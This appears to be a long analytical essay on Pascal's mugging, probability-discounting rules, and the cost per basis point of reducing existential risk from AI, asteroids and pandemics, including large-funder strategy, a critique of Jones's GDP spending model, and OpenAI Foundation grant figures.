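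In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of claiming magical powers. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, even a 10^-40 chance that the mugger's plan prevents extinction is worth a trillion lives in expectation.

### Why a high baseline risk is no defence

People who work on AI safety sometimes answer that their cause can't be a Pascal's mugging because catastrophe is likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this confuses the baseline risk with the risk reduction. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.)

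Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the flip will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you call this a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%. Nobody would pay him for that reason, because the chance that paying makes a difference is still tiny.

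A commenter thought the AI researchers' answer was reasonable in debates about public policy, because society as a whole can probably do something about the risk if it is high. Thornley agreed, but said that the same assumption is far too doubtful for an individual deciding what to do. He still thinks an individual's chance of averting disaster is high enough, because most of his readers are at most about four steps away from presidents and heads of AI companies. The number of steps alone doesn't determine that chance. If each person in a chain of four had a one in 100 chance of persuading the next, the chance of reaching the top would be 10^-8. With a one in ten chance at each step, it would be 10^-4. The person at the top would then have to make a decision that humanity's survival depended on.

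Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds that the mugging differs from real decisions. Pascal chooses between no chance of a reward and a tiny one, whereas a voter slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Similarly, a donation might lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Neither survival nor extinction is improbable with or without the donation, and the donation changes their probabilities only slightly. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes therefore doesn't apply, so anyone who wants to dismiss the donation needs a rule that ignores small differences in probability.

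### Setting a threshold

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making a decision. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Bernoulli wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (Monton's translation, quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*).

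Bernoulli was trying to solve the St. Petersburg paradox, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra flip, so the expected value is ½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 and so on. Every term is $1 and the series never ends, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who goes by expected value should therefore pay any sum to play, though three times out of four the prize is $4 or less. Monton would pay $50. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, this implies that he ignores sequences of more than 50 flips, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16. The probability in Bostrom's mugger example, 10^-16, is just below that threshold.

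Others have set the threshold much higher. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, because most people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Buffon's threshold is more than 100 billion times Monton's. Under it, any project that lowers existential risk by less than a basis point counts for nothing.

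Monton also argues, without relying on gambling puzzles, that because people live only once, it makes sense for them to avoid choices that will probably make their lives go badly, whatever the expected value. This is a good reason not to bet one's savings on a long shot. It applies less well to charity, because the people who would benefit don't care whether most of one donor's gifts fail.

#### Cutting a risk into slices

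Whether a probability falls below the threshold depends on how one describes the event. A 10% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly, is a risk of 2.7 in a million per day. That is less than half of Condorcet's threshold, so someone who applied the threshold to each day separately would ignore the whole risk.

In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which every outcome is improbable enough to be ignored. Suppose you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 100. A computer picks a whole number from −1 to 999 at random and pays you that many dollars. The game is worth $499 on average, and you can lose at most a dollar. But each number has a probability of one in 1,001, so you would ignore every outcome.

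Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore small risks have no reason to prefer a much smaller risk to a small one, or a mild disaster to an equally likely terrible one.

A version called tail discounting avoids the slicing problem. It arranges all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end. This excludes the mugger's reward, which lies at the far end, but barely weakens the case for preventing extinction. According to a forum *Summary* of Kosonen's later work, there is a real chance of a future better than extinction and a real chance of one worse, with more suffering than happiness. Extinction therefore lies in the middle, where changes in its probability count in full. Tail discounting also wouldn't necessarily exclude the enormous futures. Bostrom gave his estimate of 10^52 lives a 1% chance of being right,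 which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of discounting small probabilities either recommends some gambles as extreme as the ones it was meant to rule out or produces circular preferences. The argument also covers methods whose threshold varies with the situation.

### Contributions that seem to make no difference

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. The hardest objection she considers is that one person's chance of affecting whether humanity goes extinct is so low that it should be ignored (the no-difference argument). She replies with a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have many defences, each cheap but very unlikely to work.

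Rethink Priorities reports numbers that the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell gave for a case of this kind. In his example, probabilities below one in 100 million are ignored, and each defence has a one in a billion chance of working. Suppose that the asteroid will certainly kill all 8 billion people unless a missile hits it, that each missile costs $100, and that each missile's chance of hitting is independent of the others.

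- With a billion missiles, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − (1 − 10^-9)^1,000,000,000, or 63%.
- With 5 billion, it is 99.3%, at a total cost of $500 billion.
- The first missile saves 10^-9 × 8 billion = 8 lives in expectation, at $12.50 each.
- The last of the 5 billion matters only if all the others miss, so it saves 0.054 lives, at about $1,900 each.

Each missile is more cost-effective than bed nets, which save a life for every $5,000 spent. But each missile's chance of success is at most a tenth of the threshold below which some people ignore probabilities, so those people will launch none of them, and everyone will die.

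The same thing can happen with donations. Suppose a programme lowers existential risk at $100 million per basis point. A donor who gives $1 million lowers the risk by one in a million. A thousand people who give $1,000 each lower it by the same total, but each gift lowers it by only one in a billion. If we ignore probabilities below one in 100 million, we count the large gift but none of the small ones, even though together they do exactly as much good.

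#### If the group's act is what counts

Kosonen proposes that people should consider the chance that the group as a whole makes a difference. In the asteroid case that chance is 99.3%, so everyone should launch. For AI, she suggests that $1 billion of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. This estimate is deliberately cautious and assumes a 0.1% risk and a 1% relative reduction. It implies a price of $10 billion per basis point, a hundred times Zhang's figure. A donor's $10,000 share of that programme would reduce the risk by 10^-10.

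The group's reduction of 10^-5 is far above Monton's threshold and slightly above Condorcet's, but it is below Buffon's. If risk reduction were proportional to spending, the group would need to spend $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000. So treating the donations as a group's act helps only if the group is large enough to reach the chosen threshold.

A commenter on the summary objected that a lone donor can't choose what everyone else does. She can only compare her own options, and the group's chance of success isn't a feature of any of them. One answer is that she should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, but others won't follow a rule just because she does. Another is that her choice is evidence of what similar people will choose. The commenter found the second answer more plausible, but doubted that it adds enough unless the universe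 contains a vast number of people like her.

The objection is right that she can't take credit for the whole group's effect, but that doesn't mean she should treat her own effect as zero. A single missile saves eight lives in expectation for $100 even if nobody else launches one, and she can work this out without considering the group. The example of the group matters because it shows that ignoring such chances leads to disaster.

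It also supports Yudkowsky's distinction between a small share of a large effort and a gamble on a single unlikely claim. If a million people give their wallets to the same mugger, the chance that he has magic powers and keeps his promises is still 10^-16, because either he is telling the truth or he isn't. The chances of success do add up across missiles that succeed or fail independently, and donations add up in a programme that needs all of them. A donation to a project whose central idea has a one in a billion chance of being right is more like a payment to the mugger, because a billion further donations wouldn't make the idea any more likely to be right.

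### One in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks, and that nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he estimates the chance of a failure on a typical flight at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million. Yet airliners can fly on one engine, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. A pilot who skipped one training session would probably never need it, and one session reduces the chance of a crash on each flight by far less than one in a million, but passengers still expect pilots to train.

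Voting is his other main example. In an election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between 1/N and 10/N, so it can be less than one in a million when many more than 10 million people vote. Suppose the chance is one in 10 million, and the better party would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. One vote is then worth 10^-7 × $30 billion = $3,000 to the public. Someone who ignored all chances below one in a million would value it at zero.

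Lewis also considers repeated small risks. From British injury figures, he estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being seriously injured. For such reasons he thinks that even one in a million may be too strict a threshold, and that a risk should count if some reasonable way of grouping it brings it above that level. He doesn't claim that anyone should act on a chance of 10^-60.

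*Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that people should therefore make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas giving up a career or a fortune is a large sacrifice. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the examples as proof that existential risk work is worth its cost, but it doesn't undermine Lewis's narrower point that whether to take a precaution depends on its cost and benefit. If airlines spend too much on safety, it is because the benefits don't justify the expense, not because the probabilities are too small to consider.

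### How well grounded a probability is

Yetter-Chappell suggested to Lewis that the size of a probability matters less than the evidence for it, and that a small probability is a problem only if it is both ridiculously tiny and poorly supported. If an election affects N people and each voter has about a one in N chance of deciding it, voting seems equally worthwhile however large N is. The chance is not suspicious however small it gets, because everyone understands how elections work. Yetter-Chappell would also trust a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction if it came from a well-tested model of asteroids. The mugger's odds are different, because they are more or less invented and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

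A very small chance of preventing extinction can be worth little even if we take the probability at face value. A one in a trillion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 0.008 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, a donor who counts only people alive today should pay $40 for it. A donor who also counts 10^16 future lives should pay $50 million.

Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to adjust the estimate for weak evidence, by moving it towards a sceptical prior as described in the previous section, and then act on the result. This seems better than a separate rule, which would penalise an estimate twice if a donor had already lowered it because the evidence is poor.

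#### Rounding down what the evidence can't resolve

Rethink Priorities uses a similar idea to argue for rounding some probabilities down to zero. A ruler marked only in centimetres may show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 cm. Evidence about probabilities also has limited resolution. If it is too coarse to distinguish one in a billion from zero, people may be allowed to treat the two as equal, just as they might treat 50.001% as 50%. The threshold then comes from the evidence, so nobody has to explain why the rules of rational choice change at some arbitrary number.

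Monton makes the related point that anyone who refuses the mugger might meet another who offers twice as much. To decide by expected value, Pascal would have to know whether this is more or less than half as likely as the first mugger paying up, which nobody can judge.

The asteroid is again the hardest case. Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Rethink Priorities concedes that rounding down to zero "seems reckless" here. Zero is only the lowest number in the range, and a missile with the midpoint chance, one in 1.8 billion, would save 4.4 lives in expectation. The article's best answer is that people may choose which number in the range to act on based on how bad a mistake would be. Wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the planet, so they should pick a higher number. Rounding down is more defensible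 when errors in either direction could be equally serious, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and knock an asteroid towards Earth.

How much this argument excludes depends on whether the evidence has to measure the baseline risk precisely or only a project's effect on it. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI is 10% or 9.9999%, so rounding the baseline risk would treat every small reduction as zero. But donors usually estimate a project's effect directly, and they may have good evidence that it is above zero even if they have little idea of the baseline.

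### Why a general ban runs into trouble

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that you should give up any sure benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Tarsney asks whether rationality could instead require you to refuse some of these gambles, however large the prize. For that requirement to cover voting and existential risk, some sure improvement would always have to be better than a sufficiently small shift in probability, no matter what outcomes the shift is between.

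He proves that such a ban conflicts with three principles that are hard to give up: preferences shouldn't go in a circle, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and any outcome could be a little better. His proof is general, but an example using a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers shows how it works. Suppose a donor thinks that saving one life for certain is always better than changing the probability of anything else by one in 1,000.

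1. At the start, the charity will save 1,001 lives whichever number comes up.
2. Someone offers to save one more life on every number in exchange for 1,001 fewer on number 1. She accepts, since the loss has only a one in 1,000 chance of mattering. Number 1 now saves one life, and the others save 1,002 each.
3. She accepts the same trade for number 2, then number 3, and so on through all 1,000 numbers.
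4. Every number has now gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so the charity will save 1,000 lives for certain.

She prefers each position to the one before it, but the last is plainly worse than the first. With a threshold of 10^-15, completing the cycle would take 10^15 trades, and Tarsney accepts that hardly anyone could exploit such a person. He still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

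Putting an upper limit on how much good an outcome can count for stops Pascal's mugger, because no promised reward can then be large enough to make up for its tiny probability. But someone who accepts such a limit may still prefer even a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving a life for certain. If humanity will probably survive and have a future whose value is close to the limit, saving one more life adds almost nothing.

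None of this means that Pascal must pay. Tarsney could derive a weak form of fanaticism only from more disputed premises, including the premise that a rational person can rank every pair of options. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should reject that premise and accept that sometimes neither option is preferable. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues for a firmer rejection of fanaticism. Some philosophers say that people's intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, but Barrett replies that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger with reflection.

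### Three sizes of reduction

The table applies these rules to a single contribution that lowers existential risk by one in a million, one in a billion or 10^-17.

| Rule | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 10^-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, applied to the contribution | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton's threshold, applied to the contribution | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
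| A threshold applied to the group's act | Depends on the group's total | Depends on the group's total | Depends on the group's total |
| Tail discounting | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Lewis's one in a million | Counts | Counts as part of a large enough effort | Counts as part of a large enough effort |
| Yetter-Chappell's criterion | Counts | Counts if well grounded | Counts if well grounded |
| Rounding down | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

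A reduction in risk that is large enough to count may still be poor value for money. If $1 million lowers the risk by 10^-6, it saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation, compared with 200 if the money goes to a malaria charity. Someone would turn that down only if they had a high threshold for ignoring small probabilities or did not trust the estimate. If $1 million lowers the risk by only 10^-9, it saves eight people alive today in expectation, and the malaria charity does more good unless more than 200 billion lives are at stake.

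If $1 million lowers existential risk by 10^-17, the project beats malaria prevention only if more than 2 × 10^19 lives are at stake, which is 2,000 times Bostrom's conservative figure. People who expect fewer future lives than that can reject the project on expected value alone, so only those who expect more have to decide whether to trust the 10^-17 estimate. Estimates this small can have an empirical basis. Kosonen calculates that spending $10,000 on detecting asteroids lowers the risk of extinction this century by about 3 × 10^-17, using risks that astronomers can estimate. Monton's threshold would rule out both that donation and paying the mugger, while Yetter-Chappell's criterion would rule out only paying the mugger.

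## What a funder with a large budget can do differently

A foundation with $10 billion can change the price of risk reduction, whereas a donor with $1 million can't and does best by giving everything to the best project she can find. The foundation's effect on existential risk may also not be tiny. At $1 billion per basis point, $10 billion lowers the risk by ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million people alive today in expectation. That is a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, ten times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability. Most of the dispute about very small chances therefore doesn't apply to this funder, although the size of its effect is still hard to estimate.

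### Moving along the curve

In the earlier example of logarithmic returns, each doubling of a field's spending removes ten basis points, and the next basis point costs about $70 million once the total is $1 billion. Spending another $10 billion takes the total to $11 billion, which is 3.46 doublings, so it removes 35 basis points at an average of $290 million each. The last one costs about $760 million. If the initial price had held, the same $10 billion would have removed 144 basis points.

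A large funder can buy more risk reduction by spreading its money across fields. If two fields have this same curve and each has spent $1 billion, giving $5 billion to each buys 52 basis points in total, about 50% more than giving $10 billion to one. The funder gets the most from its budget by dividing it so that the next basis point costs the same in both fields. A donor with $1 million gains almost nothing by splitting her gift, because it barely changes the cost of a basis point in either field.

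The funder should also stop when the next basis point costs more than it is worth. If only people alive today count, a basis point is worth $4 billion, and in this example the next one costs that much once the field has spent about $58 billion. The $4 billion figure assumes that malaria charities could still save lives at $5,000 each after receiving billions more. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes a similar assumption. If malaria charities also become less cost-effective as spending grows, the funder should continue past $58 billion.

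Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how little people now spend on the long-term future, and they aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider how far the case for the next few projects extends to many more.

### What a large budget can buy

A large funder can finish a stepped project by itself. It could pay for the whole $1 billion network of shelters in the earlier example, whereas a small donor has to guess how much others will give.

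A large funder can also pay to find out which programmes work. Suppose it has $10 billion and two programmes to choose from. One costs $100 million per basis point of risk reduction and the other costs $1 billion, but the funder can't tell which is which. For simplicity, assume both costs per basis point stay constant.

- Choosing blindly buys an expected (100 + 10) ÷ 2 = 55 basis points.
- A $200 million study that always identifies the better programme leaves $9.8 billion, which buys 98.
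- A study that is right only three times in four still leads to 0.75 × 98 + 0.25 × 9.8 = 76.

The perfect study would pay for itself for any funder with a budget above about $440 million. Real studies of existential risk can't compare two programmes this cleanly, because nobody observes the risk falling. They can answer narrower questions, such as whether a sensor detects a new pathogen or whether a method for controlling AI systems fails under attack.

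Greaves and MacAskill think the option of funding research makes their case much stronger. Even if no known project beats bed nets today, research might find one that does, provided later funders act on the results. They also suggest saving the money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. At a 5% return, the fund doubles in about 14 years. But if the field's total spending also doubles in that time, and the returns to that spending are logarithmic, the cost of reducing risk by one basis point doubles too. The fund then gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the catastrophe comes first.

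Persuading a government to spend can be cheaper than paying for the work directly. Suppose a $100 million campaign raises by one percentage point the chance that the United States adopts Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. On their cautious assumption that the package lowers risk by ten basis points, the campaign lowers risk by an expected 0.1 basis points, at a cost of $1 billion per basis point. On their best guess of 50 basis points, the cost falls to $200 million per basis point. Taxpayers would also pay an expected $4 billion, which would raise the cost on the cautious assumption to $41 billion per basis point. Whether the funder should count that spending depends on what the government would otherwise do with the money.

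### Why more money may do less good

A large funder may run out of capable people to hire before it runs out of money. Sempere estimates that one person in the AI safety community costs about $102,000 a year. At that rate, $1 billion a year would pay for 9,800 people, but the middle of his range for the size of the whole community is about 1,730. Training thousands of researchers and finding people who can supervise them both take years. If the funder doubles salaries to speed up hiring, and the same people do the same work, each basis point of risk reduction costs twice as much. The funder can spend money faster on stockpiles and vaccine factories, but these may reduce risk less per dollar.

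A large funder may also displace other donors. If it gives $100 million to a project that others would have supported with $60 million, and they withdraw, the project ends up with only $40 million more than it would have had. Nothing is lost if the other donors move their $60 million to equally good work on existential risk, but if they spend it on themselves, the funder has paid $100 million for $40 million of extra work. The funder can reduce the problem by asking other donors about their plans or by offering to match their gifts, though a matching offer changes nothing if the funder would have given the money regardless.

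Mistakes also grow with the budget. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* is a forum post about Jones's work on how much to spend ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). One commenter on the post noted that many people trying to reduce the risk from AI accuse many others of having increased it. The commenter was alarmed by the idea of $100 billion a year and called it a "tsunami of money".

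The possibility of harm enters the calculation in the same way as for a small grant. A $10 billion programme that either lowers existential risk by 20 basis points or raises it by as much is expected to do more good than spending the money on bed nets if the chance of harm is 40%, but less if it is 45%. However, one foundation's mistake can set the direction of a whole field, while a thousand independent donors are unlikely to all make the same one. The foundation can at least afford to pay critics, and it can try a small part of the programme first, while it is still possible to stop.

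### How much a whole economy should spend

Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that few people think this was the ideal amount, but the example shows that spending large sums is not absurd.

His model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and safety for the next ten years. At the end of that period, the catastrophe either happens or never will. In the baseline case described earlier, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and the first year's GDP removes half of that. The person should spend until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it could buy. Jones writes this as

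**share spent ÷ share consumed = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life.**

The elasticity is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. It reflects how effective spending is and how fast its returns diminish. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so an American life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. With an elasticity of only 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

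The full model gives much larger shares. The right-hand column of the table shows the results after correcting an apparent error in the units, explained below.

| Case | Best share of GDP per year, as published | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
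| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | About 5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the first dollar spent on safety bought less than a dollar's worth of expected lives. This happens when the risk is small, when money can remove little of it, or when spending is ineffective. When he let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of the runs.

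#### A problem with the units

The published shares conflict with another of Jones's figures. He calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk in the baseline case is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be that his equation uses ten years' income as the unit for the effect of spending but one year's income for the value of life, so lives count ten times too much. Solving the equation with these mismatched units reproduces the shares in the March 2025 version of his paper. With consistent units, the first dollar in the baseline case buys safety worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The averages from the random runs are presumably too high for the same reason.

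Heavy spending is still worthwhile if the risk is larger. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend each year rises above zero once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and it reaches about 8% at a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion holds if those estimates are roughly right and most of the danger falls within ten years.

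In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

#### Billions and trillions

The commenter who feared a tsunami of money also asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. His baseline assumptions imply that in a $30 trillion economy, even the first basis point costs about $870 billion. A $10 billion foundation would then lower the risk by only about one in a million, compared with one in 1,000 at the $1 billion per basis point used earlier. Jones's curve doesn't include cheap early projects. If such projects exist, the government should fund them, since a basis point saves about 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion at his value of $10 million each. Spending billions on AI safety could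 therefore be right for a country even if spending trillions would be wrong.

### The asteroid survey, a completed purchase

The search for large asteroids near Earth is a rare example of a funded effort to reduce existential risk that is largely complete. Greaves and MacAskill say NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of the asteroids at least 1 km across and nearly all of those at least 10 km across, the size most likely to threaten humanity's survival.

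Before the survey, the estimated chance that an asteroid of the larger size would hit Earth within a century was about one in 1.5 million. It is now one in 150 million. This hundredfold fall doesn't measure how much the spending reduced the risk, because the large asteroids astronomers found would all have missed Earth anyway. The survey could prevent extinction only if it found one that was going to hit and people then managed to deflect it or survive the impact.

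Greaves and MacAskill take their assumptions about this from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*:

- An asteroid at least 10 km across hits Earth within a century: one in 1.5 million.
- If so, it would cause extinction without any warning: 1%.
- If so, a warning allows people to prevent extinction: 5%.

The product is a risk reduction of 3.3 × 10^-10. Dividing by $71 million gives a reduction of about 5 × 10^-16 for every $100 spent. The cost of saving a life depends on how many future people there will be.

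| Expected future people | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (their main estimate) | 500 million | $0.0000002 |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 500 | 20 cents |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 0.05 | $2,000 |

Thorstad reports their result as fourteen cents per life, which doesn't follow from any row of this table. It equals $71 million divided by 500 million lives, so he probably read the 500 million as the total for the whole survey, when it is the number of lives saved by each $100. On their main estimate, a life costs far less than fourteen cents. On their restricted estimate, it costs about $2,000, which is about 14,000 times Thorstad's figure but half the $4,000 they use for bed nets.

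#### Expensive per basis point

The asteroid survey cost $71 million for an estimated risk reduction of 3.3 × 10^-10, or about $21 trillion per basis point. Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate for AI safety is $1 billion for a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or $10 billion per basis point, which is about 2,000 times cheaper. The survey cost little and addressed a small risk, but more of its estimate rests on evidence.

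Counting only people alive today, the survey saves fewer than three lives in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction. It was still reasonable value for those people, because smaller asteroids could kill huge numbers of them without ending humanity. Newberry puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across at one in 5,000 per century and the death toll at 1.9 billion. If a warning again averts 5% of the harm, the survey saves an expected 19,000 lives. At $70 million, its approximate cost in 2013, that is $3,700 per life, about what a malaria charity spends to save one. Newberry uses a later total of $600 million and gets $31,600, though some of the later money will have gone on asteroids too small to matter here.

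Finding every remaining large asteroid would be much less cost-effective. Newberry guesses that it would cost $1.2 billion. With a remaining risk of one in 150 million and the same assumptions, each dollar would reduce extinction risk by about 1/1,700 as much as a dollar spent on the original survey did. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 people, saving a life would cost about $3.6 million. Newberry's published figure is just under $1,800, but he left out both the 1% chance of extinction and the 5% chance of preventing it, which he had included for the completed survey.

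#### Whether other risks resemble it

The risk from asteroids can be priced because craters and telescopes show how often objects of each size hit Earth, and because the number to find is countable. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* explains that scientists calculate expected deaths per year by multiplying the frequency of impacts by the share of asteroids not yet tracked and by the likely harm. In 2003, NASA estimated that the figure would be about 150 a year by 2008. Pricing the risk also requires a dollar value for each life. Darden School of Business' *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* describes an analysis in which that value mattered more than any other input, with published values ranging from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

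Even here, two of the three probabilities behind the extinction estimate are judgements. Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder, and scientists don't agree that a 10 km asteroid could cause extinction at all. If both numbers were ten times too high, the survey would have cost 100 times as much per basis point.

Natural outbreaks, like asteroid impacts, have a historical record, but the risk from an engineered pathogen depends on what people invent and choose to do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century, and their results range from one in 600,000 to one in 50. Greaves and MacAskill average the two lower estimates and get one in 22,000. If $250 billion removes 1% of that risk, each basis point of risk reduction costs $55 trillion. With the highest estimate, one in 50, it costs the $125 billion mentioned earlier.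 The baseline risk alone accounts for this 440-fold difference, since the spending and the proportional reduction are the same.

AI risk is the least like asteroid risk, because there is no record of past catastrophes and no list of dangers that researchers could complete. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. A funder could still look for tasks with a clear end, such as getting every company that sells custom DNA to screen its orders for dangerous sequences. It could count the companies and estimate the cost, but it would have to guess how much screening would reduce the risk.

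### The money available now

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was for years the main foundation paying for work on existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that it was the only major foundation focusing on risks from advanced AI, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Sempere put its total for all causes at about $10 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, now has far more. Its holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It has become the largest American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). It has paid out much less than it holds.

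| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $167 billion | OpenAI shares and rights to shares, end of 2025 |
| $25 billion | Commitment made in October 2025, with no time frame |
| At least $1 billion | Pledge made in March 2026 for the following year |
| $1 billion | Grants approved in the eight months to December 2026 |
| Several hundred million dollars | Paid out from those approved grants |
| About $41 million | Grants in 2025 |
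| $7.6 million | Grants in 2024 |

The foundation had pledged 600 times the amount of its 2025 grants before it paid out its first billion. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports the two pledges and the 2024 total. The Chinese outlet TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports the approvals and payments.

Only part of this money will go towards preventing catastrophes. The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences, "AI resilience", and civil society as its three programmes. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the resilience programme covers model safety and preparation for biological threats, but also making AI tools safer for young users. The October commitment was for health and resilience together. The foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, so it would lose money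 from any safety measure that lowered that value.

Governments can spend far more than either foundation. The package Shulman and Thornley propose would cost $40 billion a year, 40 times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge for its first year of large grants. A government can also increase its spending quickly. Newberry cites an article reporting that NASA's budget for planetary defence grew by more than 4,000% in ten years.

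### One budget at two prices

Suppose a foundation sets aside $10 billion for existential risk, which is less than half of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment. The table compares Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point with the $20 billion that Cotra described as conservative. The right-hand column is for the case where the price applies only to the next basis point, returns are logarithmic, and the field has already spent $1 billion.

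| Price of a basis point | If the price stays constant | If returns are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 basis points, $125 per life | 24 basis points, about $520 per life |
| $20 billion | 0.5 basis points, $25,000 per life | 0.12 basis points, about $104,000 per life |

The same $10 billion spent on bed nets would save 2 million people, at $5,000 per life. Counting only the lives of people alive today, existential risk work does much more good than that at the lower price, even with diminishing returns, but much less at the higher price.

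A funder who can't tell which price is right can still compare how many people each option would save in expectation. If prices stay constant, the existential risk programme saves more as long as the lower price has more than about a 2% chance of being right. With logarithmic returns, that chance has to be more than about 10%.
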